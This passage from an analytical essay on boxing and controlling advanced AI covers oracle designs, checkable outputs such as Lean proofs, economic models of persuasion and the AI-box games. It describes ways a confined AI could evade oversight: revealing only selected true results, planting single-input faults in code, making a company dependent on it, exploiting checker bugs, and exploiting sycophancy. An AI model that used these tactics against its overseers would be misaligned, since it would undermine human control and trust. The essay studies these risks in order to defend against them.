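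The result limits what a system can do if it may only answer yes or no. Each answer has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit of information. Even if the system has read every document in the company, that reading can improve its control by at most one bit per answer beyond what a fixed answer would achieve.

However, the blind term can be large. Someone who orders a bank to close every branch puts hundreds of branches into the same state without needing to know what any of them was doing. Choosing a good blind action also draws on general knowledge of how a system behaves, which the bound does not count as observation. Yudkowsky's no-reply version of the argument relies on this kind of knowledge. A system trained on huge amounts of human text might know how most readers respond to a certain kind of message without observing the particular reader. Touchette and Lloyd themselves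 say that control requires more than limiting entropy. Even if the oracle removes only one bit of uncertainty, that bit may be whether the bank survives.

They also applied the bound to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. If the range of possible states doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one bit of new observation per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Cutting off an AI's view of the world therefore hampers a long plan in a chaotic setting much more than a single act.

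### Restricting the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their *low-bandwidth oracle* around a limit on output. People draw up a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to the system's release, and the oracle picks one. They might check each answer, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. A five-bit limit permits 32 answers and is equivalent to between four and eight characters of ordinary English, which leaves little room for persuasion. But nobody knows how long the shortest dangerous message is, and its length presumably depends on the reader.

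The design is meant to prevent escape through the content of an answer, but the oracle can still make a harmful choice from the list. If the 32 answers are the names of companies and a pension fund will buy whichever one the oracle names, the oracle can direct a lot of money. The purchase may also push up the price and make the oracle's forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer stays the best after people have heard it. They also require that the oracle optimize only for the reward for its next answer, so it has no incentive to do alone what two colluding oracles might do together.

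All this makes the oracle less useful. Its owners must think of the possible answers in advance, they get no explanation of the one it picks, and they need some way to judge that answer. If they ask which of several research projects to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The owners must therefore pay for a second project. The design also assumes that no unintended physical signals carry information out of the box.

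The counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads, needs no such list. Its reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if only the automatic scorer sees the answer and 0 otherwise. S scores the answer o against the true value F, for instance by subtracting the squared error. With squared error, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible values, so if a profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the best answer is 5. The oracle's answers are always predictions of what would happen if nobody read them.

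*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show why an oracle that cares only about this reward has no motive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The same reward also makes the oracle good at giving warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. If an oracle predicts a factory fire and the owner repairs the wiring, the prediction turns out false. An oracle rewarded for being right in the ordinary way would therefore have a reason not to give the warning, but the counterfactual oracle does not, because it is scored only when the owner has not heard from it.

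But on those occasions the owner must go without the answer, even if it warned of a fire. He can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which he had read the second one's answer. If the question was whether a medical treatment works, somebody still has to test the treatment so that the scorer has a result to use. Learning is also slow, because if one answer in a hundred goes to the scorer, 1,000 scored answers take about 100,000 questions.

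The predictions also assume that nobody reads them, which is usually false. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation of company profits, the error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not, because publication changed the profits.

In a 2019 post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered prizes for useful questions to put to either kind of oracle. One of his own examples was which research team would most consistently outperform another. To make that question scorable, the funders had to commit to choosing two teams at random whenever the answer went unread, funding both for a year and comparing the results. Some entrants misunderstood the designs, and Armstrong had to remind them that every question must come with an automated way to check the answer. The company's fifty-page reorganisation plan has no obvious check of this kind, except to reorganise the company at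 random and measure how it performs.

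## Whether an output can be both useful and checkable

The company wants a fifty-page plan because nobody there could write one as good, and the Alice argument is about requests like this. Yudkowsky and Soares write in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that anyone could make an AI safe by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. But owners who want a cure for cancer have to ask it for something, and a request for new technology is already "an incredibly rich channel of influence".

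Suppose the system gives Alice instructions for a better battery. She follows them and the battery works, but she doesn't know why step 40 calls for a particular coating. If the coating also does something that the system wants and she doesn't, she has unknowingly caused that too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking such an invention to understanding a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick you. They conclude that no hands can be "wielded only for good purposes".

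But Alice chooses which instructions to follow. If she could tell the harmful ones from the useful ones, she could follow only the useful ones, and the owners would have both safety and usefulness. The dilemma therefore assumes that she can't tell them apart. To escape it, the owners need a check that only harmless outputs can pass, or at least one that the system can't get a harmful output through, but they don't need to be able to produce the output themselves.

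### Why people might not foresee the effects

Yudkowsky defends the premise in items 28 to 30 of his essay for MIRI. In item 28, he argues that an AI smarter than its operators in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't go through all the possibilities it examined. In item 29, he argues that inspecting an output doesn't reveal its effects on the world.

Item 30 applies both points to plans. If a plan achieves something people couldn't achieve alone, it must use some fact they didn't know, so their own knowledge won't tell them everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky adds that an AI whose plans you can fully understand in advance is much weaker than humans in the relevant field, because you couldn't be sure of understanding the plans of even a person as clever as you who was trying to fool you.

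Elsewhere in the essay he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. They could still build one and feel the cold air, so they could check that it works without understanding it. They would have more trouble finding out what else it does. Engineers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, and the chemicals cooled things as promised. Chemists didn't work out until 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, even though nobody had been trying to hide the danger.

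The argument depends mostly on item 29. Item 28 matters less than it seems, because someone who hires a locksmith needs to know only whether the door opens, not which keys he tried. But item 29 is about all the consequences of an output, and an AI's owners sometimes need to know only one property of it.

### When checking is easier than finding

Barak and Edelman rely on the principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one, which clearly holds for Sudoku. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, note that solving a Sudoku puzzle can be painstaking but checking the solution takes seconds.

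The 3-SAT problem shows how large the difference between finding an answer and checking it can be. The task is to set yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its specified value. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, but a computer can check a proposed setting by reading through the list once.

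NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has published a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a central algebraic analogue of this conjecture on the same day in November 2026.

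A month earlier, AI had narrowed the gap between finding and checking solutions by making them faster to find. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it too, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that a computer could hold in memory. In any case, finding solutions faster doesn't make them harder to check.

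The principle applies only if somebody has written down what counts as a solution and the solution itself contains the evidence that it is correct. A completed Sudoku grid shows that the puzzle has a solution, but showing that it has only one requires ruling out all the alternatives. Similarly, showing that a plan will do no harm requires ruling out every way it could cause harm, and nobody has written down the rules of the world in which the plan would operate.

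In Barak and Edelman's chess example, a program may find that its best move is to sacrifice its queen, because it has a good response to every possible reply. The only explanation may be a tree of moves and countermoves that grows exponentially with its depth. A good answer therefore doesn't always come with a short justification, even when the rules are fully specified.

### A formal proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the author's motives don't affect the result. According to Anthropic, Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need about five months to read it all.

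People can accept a proof that they couldn't have found and don't understand. Yudkowsky's inference from "we couldn't have worked this out" to "we can't check it" fails for such proofs.

People who use Lean to check a proof still have to read the statement of the theorem. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies the wrong statement. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Szeider read the Lean statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expressed the intended theorem, though with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's.

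A hostile author might also attack the checker. Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws, but he saw no sign of this happening. By late November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several results without one had failed. The owners can make such an attack harder by running a second checker written by someone else.

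Machine checking also catches honest mistakes quickly. In August 2026, the cryptography researcher Daniel Simon posted a draft describing a fast quantum algorithm for a problem related to modern encryption. Nine days later, Bernstein (2026) pointed to a computer-checked proof by three other researchers that the computation the algorithm needs, relative to its chance of success, grows exponentially.

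The proof itself is a very wide channel. Its thirteen million lines could include a message to whoever reads them, or code that runs while Lean processes the file. Cautious owners could choose the statement themselves, run the checker on an isolated machine, delete the proof and keep only the verdict, which is one bit. The system's only remaining choice would be whether to supply a valid proof. The owners would still learn that the theorem is true, which is very valuable for a famous conjecture, so the safe-but-useless dilemma fails almost completely. But they would lose the ideas in the proof, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct those ideas themselves.

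### The lattice results of November 2026

A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, often in hundreds of dimensions, and some encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in it. Governments have been moving to these schemes because they should withstand quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean had checked the proofs. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice schemes.

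Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks before. Their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), explains that the attack works on certain *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. The computation it needs grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n measures the size of each structured part. This is much slower than exponential growth. But at the sizes in the current US standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

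The proof establishes how the computation needed for the attack grows, without anybody having to run the attack. This addresses an engineer's objection, relayed by Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, that nobody can check the weakness without a suitable quantum computer. Knowing how the computation grows is valuable to people who must choose encryption that will last for decades. CIRG recommended standardising more schemes based on diverse designs, and people could understand why without trusting Claude's motives.

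Anthropic also told the cryptographers that it had found no better non-quantum attacks on any mainstream lattice system, which could not be checked in this way. A proof can show that an attack works, but a report that a search found nothing comes with no proof. A system with the goal of keeping a weak scheme in use could leave its weakness unreported. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent, which would help outsiders judge such reports.

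#### What the proof leaves open

Lean certified the theorems, but it could not check the effects of publishing them. For two weeks before publication, people on social media spread false claims that an AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Tangermann reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the day of publication. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and a published theorem is available to attackers as well as defenders.

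The same problem had come up in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but a similar attack on a scheme in daily use would be just as easy to check and far more dangerous to publish.

Governments faced this choice in December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the next day a British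 official confirmed that a discovery about algorithms in current use was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms. Confirming that the discovery was valid did not settle whether to publish it.

An AI could steer people without ever giving a false proof, by choosing which true results to reveal. Suppose it has found a thousand true results and wants people to abandon a particular encryption scheme. It can reveal only the results that make the scheme look bad, all of which will pass the check. If its owners set the questions themselves, the AI has less room to steer them, but they miss discoveries they wouldn't have thought to ask for. The dilemma therefore still applies, though less strongly, when the system chooses which theorems to prove and people act on them.

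### A piece of software

Barak and Edelman argue that people can judge software on its own merits, as they can bridges and scientific papers. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. Barak and Edelman grant that an AI trained to pass such tests may exploit gaps in them, but they think standard training methods can probably correct this.

Ordinary software tests protect against accidents much better than against sabotage. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A million random tests will probably find a mistake that affects one input in a thousand. But if the author has planted a fault that only a single input triggers, the same tests have about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding it. A reviewer might notice the fault by reading the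 code, unless the author has disguised it well.

*Formal verification* closes this gap by proving that a program meets its specification for every input, so the software can be checked much as the formal proof can. Barak and Edelman hope that people with AI tools could vastly expand the range of verified systems and so protect sensitive resources from hackers. But the specification may omit something important. Suppose the employee specifies that a payroll program must pay everyone the correct amount. A program could meet that specification and also send the salary file to an outside address. She has to think of this risk before she can forbid it in the specification or prevent it by running the program on a machine with no outside connection.

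The system also shouldn't write the tests for its own work. Barak and Edelman consider an AI programmer that might write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and earn easy rewards later. They think the worry is unfounded if training rewards each task separately, because training then gives the AI no incentive to accept the low reward. This argument depends on the system's goals, so it won't reassure owners who suspect that training went wrong. Those owners can have a separate system write the tests and require several people to approve each release.

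For software, the dilemma depends largely on how much work it takes to make a program safe. A small, verified program with few permissions can be quite safe and still useful to a company. With a million lines of unverified code that can access the company's bank account, the employee is much closer to Alice's position.

### A business strategy

Barak and Edelman argue that a strategy can't be assessed with confidence until somebody carries it out. They distinguish two ways for a company to use AI in planning. An *AI adviser* recommends individual decisions, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how each would improve something measurable, such as market share. An *AI CEO* chooses a whole long-term strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company keeps following it. The company's human bosses can evaluate each of the adviser's recommendations but have to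 trust the CEO's strategy blindly.

They doubt that sensible boards would trust an AI this much, or that elaborate strategies work well in an unpredictable world. But the adviser isn't as easy to check as they suggest. Suppose the fifty-page plan has ten steps, each meant to cut costs by 2%. After each step, the managers check the accounts and find that costs have fallen as planned. But each step also moves another part of the business onto the AI system, and the company dismisses the people who used to do that work. By the time the plan has passed all ten checks, the company can no longer run without the system.

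The managers could look for dependence as well as savings. But they would need to think of it first, as with the salary file, and a business has no equivalent of the isolated machine for testing the plan. Running a pilot in one branch helps with effects that appear quickly and locally. Item 29 applies to a strategy almost exactly as Yudkowsky wrote it, so the dilemma is strongest for strategies. The managers' best protection may be to prefer steps they can reverse, even if these save less money.

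### Whether a checkable output can be decisive

Yudkowsky objects to the proposal to confine AI to proofs and verified programs. He thinks that the first people to control a very powerful AI must use it for a *pivotal act*, a single large action that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example, which he doesn't recommend, is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on. In item 30, he writes that no output capable of achieving such an act is "humanly checkable" in a way that would let people use it safely after checking it.

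He argues that people can't carry out a pivotal act today, so any plan for one must rely on things they don't know, and they won't be competent to judge it. The first half is reasonable, but the second overlooks the possibility of a plan that comes with its own proof, although it is hard to see what such a proof would be about. A proof alone can't stop another company from training a model. Someone has to act, and people can't check the effects of that action.

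A checkable output might still be very powerful. If an AI found a practical method for solving every problem in NP, anyone could test it on hard puzzles. Basu and Sabin describe the possible consequences, including great advances in medicine and logistics and the collapse of widely used encryption. Such a method would disprove the claim that checkable outputs are always weak, but not Yudkowsky's sentence, which also requires the output to be safe to use.

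His reply also partly changes the subject. The any-channel argument is about whether a restricted AI can gain power, and an AI that only proves theorems its owners chose seems very unlikely to. Yudkowsky could accept this and still object that the restriction "will not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". That is a serious objection to relying on restrictions, but it depends on what a less careful competitor does with a different AI.

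The benefit can also come from many outputs combined. Barak and Edelman hope for thousands of modest verified programs, each of which someone can check, that together make computers harder to break into. No single program would be pivotal, but a competitor's AI would have to get past all of them.

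## What an adviser can do to a careful listener

Most advice comes without a machine-checkable proof. When the boxed system recommends a supplier, the employee can judge the recommendation only from the system's words, her own knowledge, and her guesses about why it might be saying this. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1980s, mostly with human advisers in mind. They usually assume a perfectly rational listener, so their results show how much an adviser could influence her even if she made no mistakes.

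### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call talk *cheap* when speaking does the speaker no direct harm and commits nobody to anything. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, who alone knows her ability. Suppose she would enjoy a demanding job if she were able and hate it if she were less able. She then has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim to be able in either case, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

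*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the cases in between. Suppose the system knows how much the company needs to spend on servers next year. The employee knows only that the figure lies between zero and £1 million, with every amount equally likely. She wants to spend exactly what the company needs, but the system would always like her to spend £100,000 more. If she believed its figures, it would add £100,000 to each one. If she subtracted £100,000 to correct for this, it would add £200,000, so no exact figure is credible.

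A vague statement can still be credible. In *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with the same proportions, in which the adviser can credibly say only whether the need is below or above £300,000. The employee then spends the average for that range, which is £150,000 or £650,000. If the real need is £200,000, the system does best if she spends £300,000. The lower budget is closer to that than the higher one, so the system tells the truth. The dividing line falls at £300,000 because, at that need, the system does best with a budget of £400,000, which is equally far from both budgets.

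The more the two sides' interests diverge, the less information the system can convey. If it wanted £10,000 too much, it could credibly distinguish seven ranges, but if it wanted £250,000 too much, it could say nothing useful. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

This is a serious obstacle for a system that only wants more access. If it would recommend a network connection whether or not the company needed one, a rational employee would learn nothing from the recommendation. But the system may be more persuasive when it has several ways to get what it wants. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to sell one of two products and doesn't care which. The buyer can therefore believe the seller about which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.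 The buyer also gains, but an employee choosing between two software tools might not if both would give the system access that she doesn't know about.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A speaker who can show evidence has more influence than one who can only make claims. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The judge initially thinks each defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts if the evidence raises that to 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

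Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everybody. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a deliberately imperfect investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that only about 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this result.

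She is still right in 70 cases out of 100, as she was when she acquitted everyone. She now correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants, whom she used to free, but she also convicts 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

A rational listener's beliefs, weighted by how often she comes to hold each one, must average back to her starting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational updating places no other restriction on the speaker. The judge, who starts out 30% sure of guilt, ends up 50% sure in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. So if some evidence makes her surer of guilt, other evidence must make her less sure. This doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted the defendants in that 40% anyway.

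The constraint means that if a listener starts with belief p and acts only when her belief reaches t, a speaker can get her to act with probability at most p/t. For the judge, this is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 1% chance that connecting the system to the network is safe, and she wants to be 95% sure before she does it. Then no selection of evidence can persuade her more than about 1.05% of the time, or persuade her wrongly more than about once in 1,900 times. These limits apply to the whole conversation, however long it lasts. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication would do better for the speaker, although their result doesn't cover payments or threats.

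This is one of the best replies to the any-channel argument, because the limit doesn't depend on the adviser's intelligence. A cleverer prosecutor might find the best investigation sooner, but he couldn't improve on it. The limit is much less reassuring for ordinary business decisions, where people often start undecided and act on modest evidence. An employee who thinks a new tool is 30% likely to be worth installing, and who will install it at 50%, is in the judge's position. Her choices may be as good as before by her own standards, even though the system gets her to install the tool 60% of the time.

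An adviser who gives candid advice can still steer a listener in this way. Everyone the prosecutor's investigation clears really is innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might frankly tell some customers that a car won't suit them, because this makes the other customers more willing to buy.

### What the limit assumes

The judge has this protection only because she knows how the prosecutor selected the evidence. If she wrongly thought his investigations were always accurate, he could implicate all 100 defendants, and she would convict them all even though only 30 are guilty. An AI's reader may find it very hard to avoid this mistake. The employee sees five reasons for choosing a supplier, but not the 500 documents from which the system picked them. If she asks how it picked those reasons, the answer also comes from the system.

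*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who reasoned perfectly but didn't know that their chatbot favoured evidence for whatever they had just said. Each user started undecided on a question of fact and exchanged up to 100 rounds of messages with the chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence, half the users became at least 99% confident of the wrong answer. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. The chatbot had no particular answer to promote, so a system that did could presumably mislead users more effectively.

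Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them. These users became confident in falsehoods less often, but some still did. The averaging constraint keeps such cases rare if the user's picture of the chatbot is accurate, including how likely it is to flatter. A user who starts out 50% sure of a false claim will then become 99% sure of it at most about once in 99 times.

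The limit also assumes that the listener draws the right conclusions from the evidence. Suppose one judge changes her mind only half as far as the evidence warrants, another changes it twice as far, and the prosecutor designs the best investigation for each of them:

| Judge | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prosecutor | 0 | 70 |
| Reasons correctly | 60 | 70 |
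| Moves half as far as she should | 43 | 87 |
| Moves twice as far as she should | 75 | 55 |
| Believes every accusation | 100 | 30 |

The stubborn judge does better than the perfectly rational one, because the prosecutor has to bring her stronger evidence. Errors in reasoning therefore don't always help the persuader. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) concludes from a related theorem about listeners who update their beliefs incorrectly that an AI that assumes everybody makes the same errors cannot be sure of having the best strategy for every listener. It would have to learn how each person reasons. But if an employee asks the AI how much weight to give a piece of evidence, she lets it do that reasoning for her, and it can choose which errors she makes.

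Finally, the limit is only as good as the listener's starting belief. If somebody had first convinced the judge that 45% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor could get convictions 90% of the time. Similarly, the employee's view of what suppliers are usually like may come from reports that the system wrote last year. If she remembers this, she can treat those reports as part of the same conversation, and the limit applies from whatever she believed before she read the first one. But if she now regards them as background knowledge, the system has chosen her starting belief.

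Background knowledge also determines which possibilities she considers. No evidence will convince a rational listener of something to which she gives zero probability. If the employee has learned everything she knows about reorganising companies from the system, she may never have considered that a plan could be designed to make the company dependent on the system. She will then read any evidence of this as evidence of something else.

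### Who decides when one side has the information

So far the listener has tried to judge each piece of advice for herself. Busy people often don't, and this can be rational. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims don't conflict too much, she approves what he proposes, because she would probably choose something worse on her own.

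Suppose the employee learns the facts herself in 10% of cases, while the system always has them. When she knows the facts, she picks the best project. Otherwise she approves the project the system proposes, which is worth 60% as much to her on average. She then gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%, of what she would get by always choosing the best project. Without the system she would get only 10%, because an uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model chooses no project. She is therefore right to accept the system's proposals, even though this means the system decides 90% of cases.

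Good advice also makes checking less worthwhile. Without an adviser, the employee would gain a project's full value by learning the facts about it, but with this one, learning them adds only the remaining 40%. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss checks less when she supervises many people or when a decision is urgent. An AI that sends the employee 200 proposals a day overloads her much as a large staff would. They also note that a subordinate might delay submitting a project the boss would dislike, to leave her less time to check it, although a wise boss would be suspicious of late proposals.

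Restricting a system to advice therefore removes its formal authority but may leave it with a great deal of real authority. This supports the any-channel argument's claim that a text-only system can gain influence without tricking anyone. But this authority is far from decisive power, because it is limited to the employee's own powers and she can overrule the system as soon as she becomes suspicious. If she may approve invoices up to £5,000, the system can at most decide which of those invoices the company pays. To get more, it would have to influence her managers as well, or help her win promotion.

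The employee's reasons for approving everything also disappear if some proposals could do serious harm. Suppose nine proposals in ten gain the company £1,000 and the tenth loses it £20,000. Approving them all loses £1,100 per proposal on average. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that the boss in their model approves blindly only because they assume no proposal her subordinate favours would leave her worse off than doing nothing. When that assumption fails, she can refuse to approve anything until he gives her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful projects. But she has to know that such projects exist, and a system that had made 1,000 good proposals and was saving the bad one for later would look just like an honest one.

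### Ignoring the advice

A listener can always ignore cheap talk. In what economists call a *babbling equilibrium*, she ignores the speaker, so he has no reason to say anything meaningful, so she is right to ignore him. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides want the same thing. But because she can ignore him, a rational listener with an accurate view of the speaker never does worse, on average, than she would have done alone. Experiments are needed to show how closely real people resemble this listener, though Farrell and Rabin remark that people question each other's statements less than they should according to the theory. Someone who doubts that she can discount a persuasive report is safer not reading it.

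A listener loses little by ignoring an adviser whose interests differ sharply from the listener's own. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model a person who must answer a set of yes-or-no questions. An AI has the answers, but its goal is to get her to say yes as often as possible. They prove that if the AI pursues this goal as well as it can, she gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right as she would have got alone. If the questions are unrelated, she gains nothing. The largest gain they found in an example was about 26%. A real assistant's interests probably overlap more with its user's, so a company would usually lose more by ignoring it.

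The company can reduce that loss by ignoring only some of the advice. It could let the system recommend suppliers but disregard its advice about its own access, budget or supervision. This rule would sacrifice very little useful advice and block the most direct route to power. The system could still gain power indirectly, for example through a cost-cutting plan that happens to move more of the business onto it.

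A listener can also use the option of ignoring advice as a threat. If the judge could commit in advance to convicting only when she was 90% sure, the prosecutor would have to improve his investigation. In 100 cases, he would get about 33 convictions and she would be right about 97 times. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a listener can force the speaker to reveal everything if she can commit to his least favourite action whenever any doubt remains. The employee could likewise refuse every request for access that comes without conclusive evidence, but that rule is hard to keep when the evidence is good but not conclusive and the deal on offer is attractive.

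All of this depends on the listener having a tolerable alternative to following the advice. The judge can ignore the prosecutor because acquitting everyone is right 70% of the time, but a company that can no longer run without its AI system can't ignore it in the same way.

### Asking somebody else

Even an unreliable second source can help. When the prosecutor's evidence implicates a defendant, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so a little more information would make her better off, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out. Suppose an independent witness is right 60% of the time. If the judge follows the witness in the 60 cases out of 100 where the prosecutor's evidence implicates the defendant, she decides 36 of them correctly instead of 30, and her total rises from 70 to 76.

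An adviser who knows about the second source can adapt to it. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who repeatedly tries to persuade a listener with outside information. The sender can't see or control that information and observes only what the listener does each time. In this model the outside source always works the same way, so the sender has a stable pattern to learn. An employee who sometimes consults a colleague, sometimes an accountant and sometimes nobody would be harder to predict.

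The second source might be another AI. Wolitzky describes a scheme for two advisers who both know the truth: the listener follows them if they agree, and if they disagree she does something they both dislike. Neither can then gain by lying alone. But the scheme is fragile if the advisers sometimes make honest mistakes, and it doesn't stop them from telling the same lie. Two copies of one model would have the same reasons to lie, and might choose the same lie without communicating.

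Advisers with different biases are more useful. If one system always wants more spending on servers and another always wants more on staff, the employee can ask each about the budget in which it has no stake. Wolitzky explains that this can reveal the whole truth when the two budgets are independent. If they come out of one fixed total, the system that favours servers has a reason to understate the need for staff. Yachbes and Tardos cite a more general result that, roughly, a person whose interests are close to a weighted average of her competing AI advisers' interests can do about as well as she would with a single adviser that shared her aims. The company would have to find systems whose biases lie on different sides of its own interests. An interest that all the systems shared, such as gaining more access, would not cancel out.

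## Experiments on whether AI can talk people into things

Theory can bound how much an adviser influences a listener who reasons perfectly, but only experiments can show how much text influences real people. The earliest experiments were games in which a person played the AI.

### The AI-box games

In March 2002, Yudkowsky offered Nathan Russell $10 if Russell could talk to him for at least two hours in a private chat channel without agreeing to release the "AI" that Yudkowsky was playing. In July he made David McFadzean a similar offer for $20. Both men agreed to release the AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a $20 game in which the losing gatekeeper paid Yudkowsky, but under the 2002 rules the AI player paid if he failed. In both versions, a gatekeeper who released the AI ended up $20 worse off than if he had refused.

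Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Some of the rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second AI-box game help the AI player. The gatekeeper must keep talking, can't consult anyone else, and has to accept the AI player's account of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has supplied one that works. Other rules help the gatekeeper. He may refuse for any reason or none, and the AI player may not offer him real money or make real threats. The biggest difference from a real box is that the gatekeeper knows that saying yes won't cause a disaster.

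The players are allowed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody has published a transcript of Yudkowsky's games. He wanted the secrecy because doubters would read the winning argument and insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. But it also prevents anyone from judging whether the argument would work outside a game. Garret, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that secret data can't be used to answer sceptics. He suggested that Yudkowsky might just have persuaded the gatekeepers that a win for the AI would draw useful attention to the dangers of AI. If so, we can learn very little from the games about real gatekeepers, who would have no such reason to give in.

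Other people have since won as the AI. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, called winning much easier than most people assume, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a loss from the gatekeeper's side. These wins suggest that winning doesn't require a talent unique to Yudkowsky, but gatekeepers who refuse for the full two hours have less reason to write about it, so published accounts may overrepresent AI wins.

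Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five games were a fair sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He aimed his offer at people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and the wins are some evidence that such people can be.

### Changing a stated opinion

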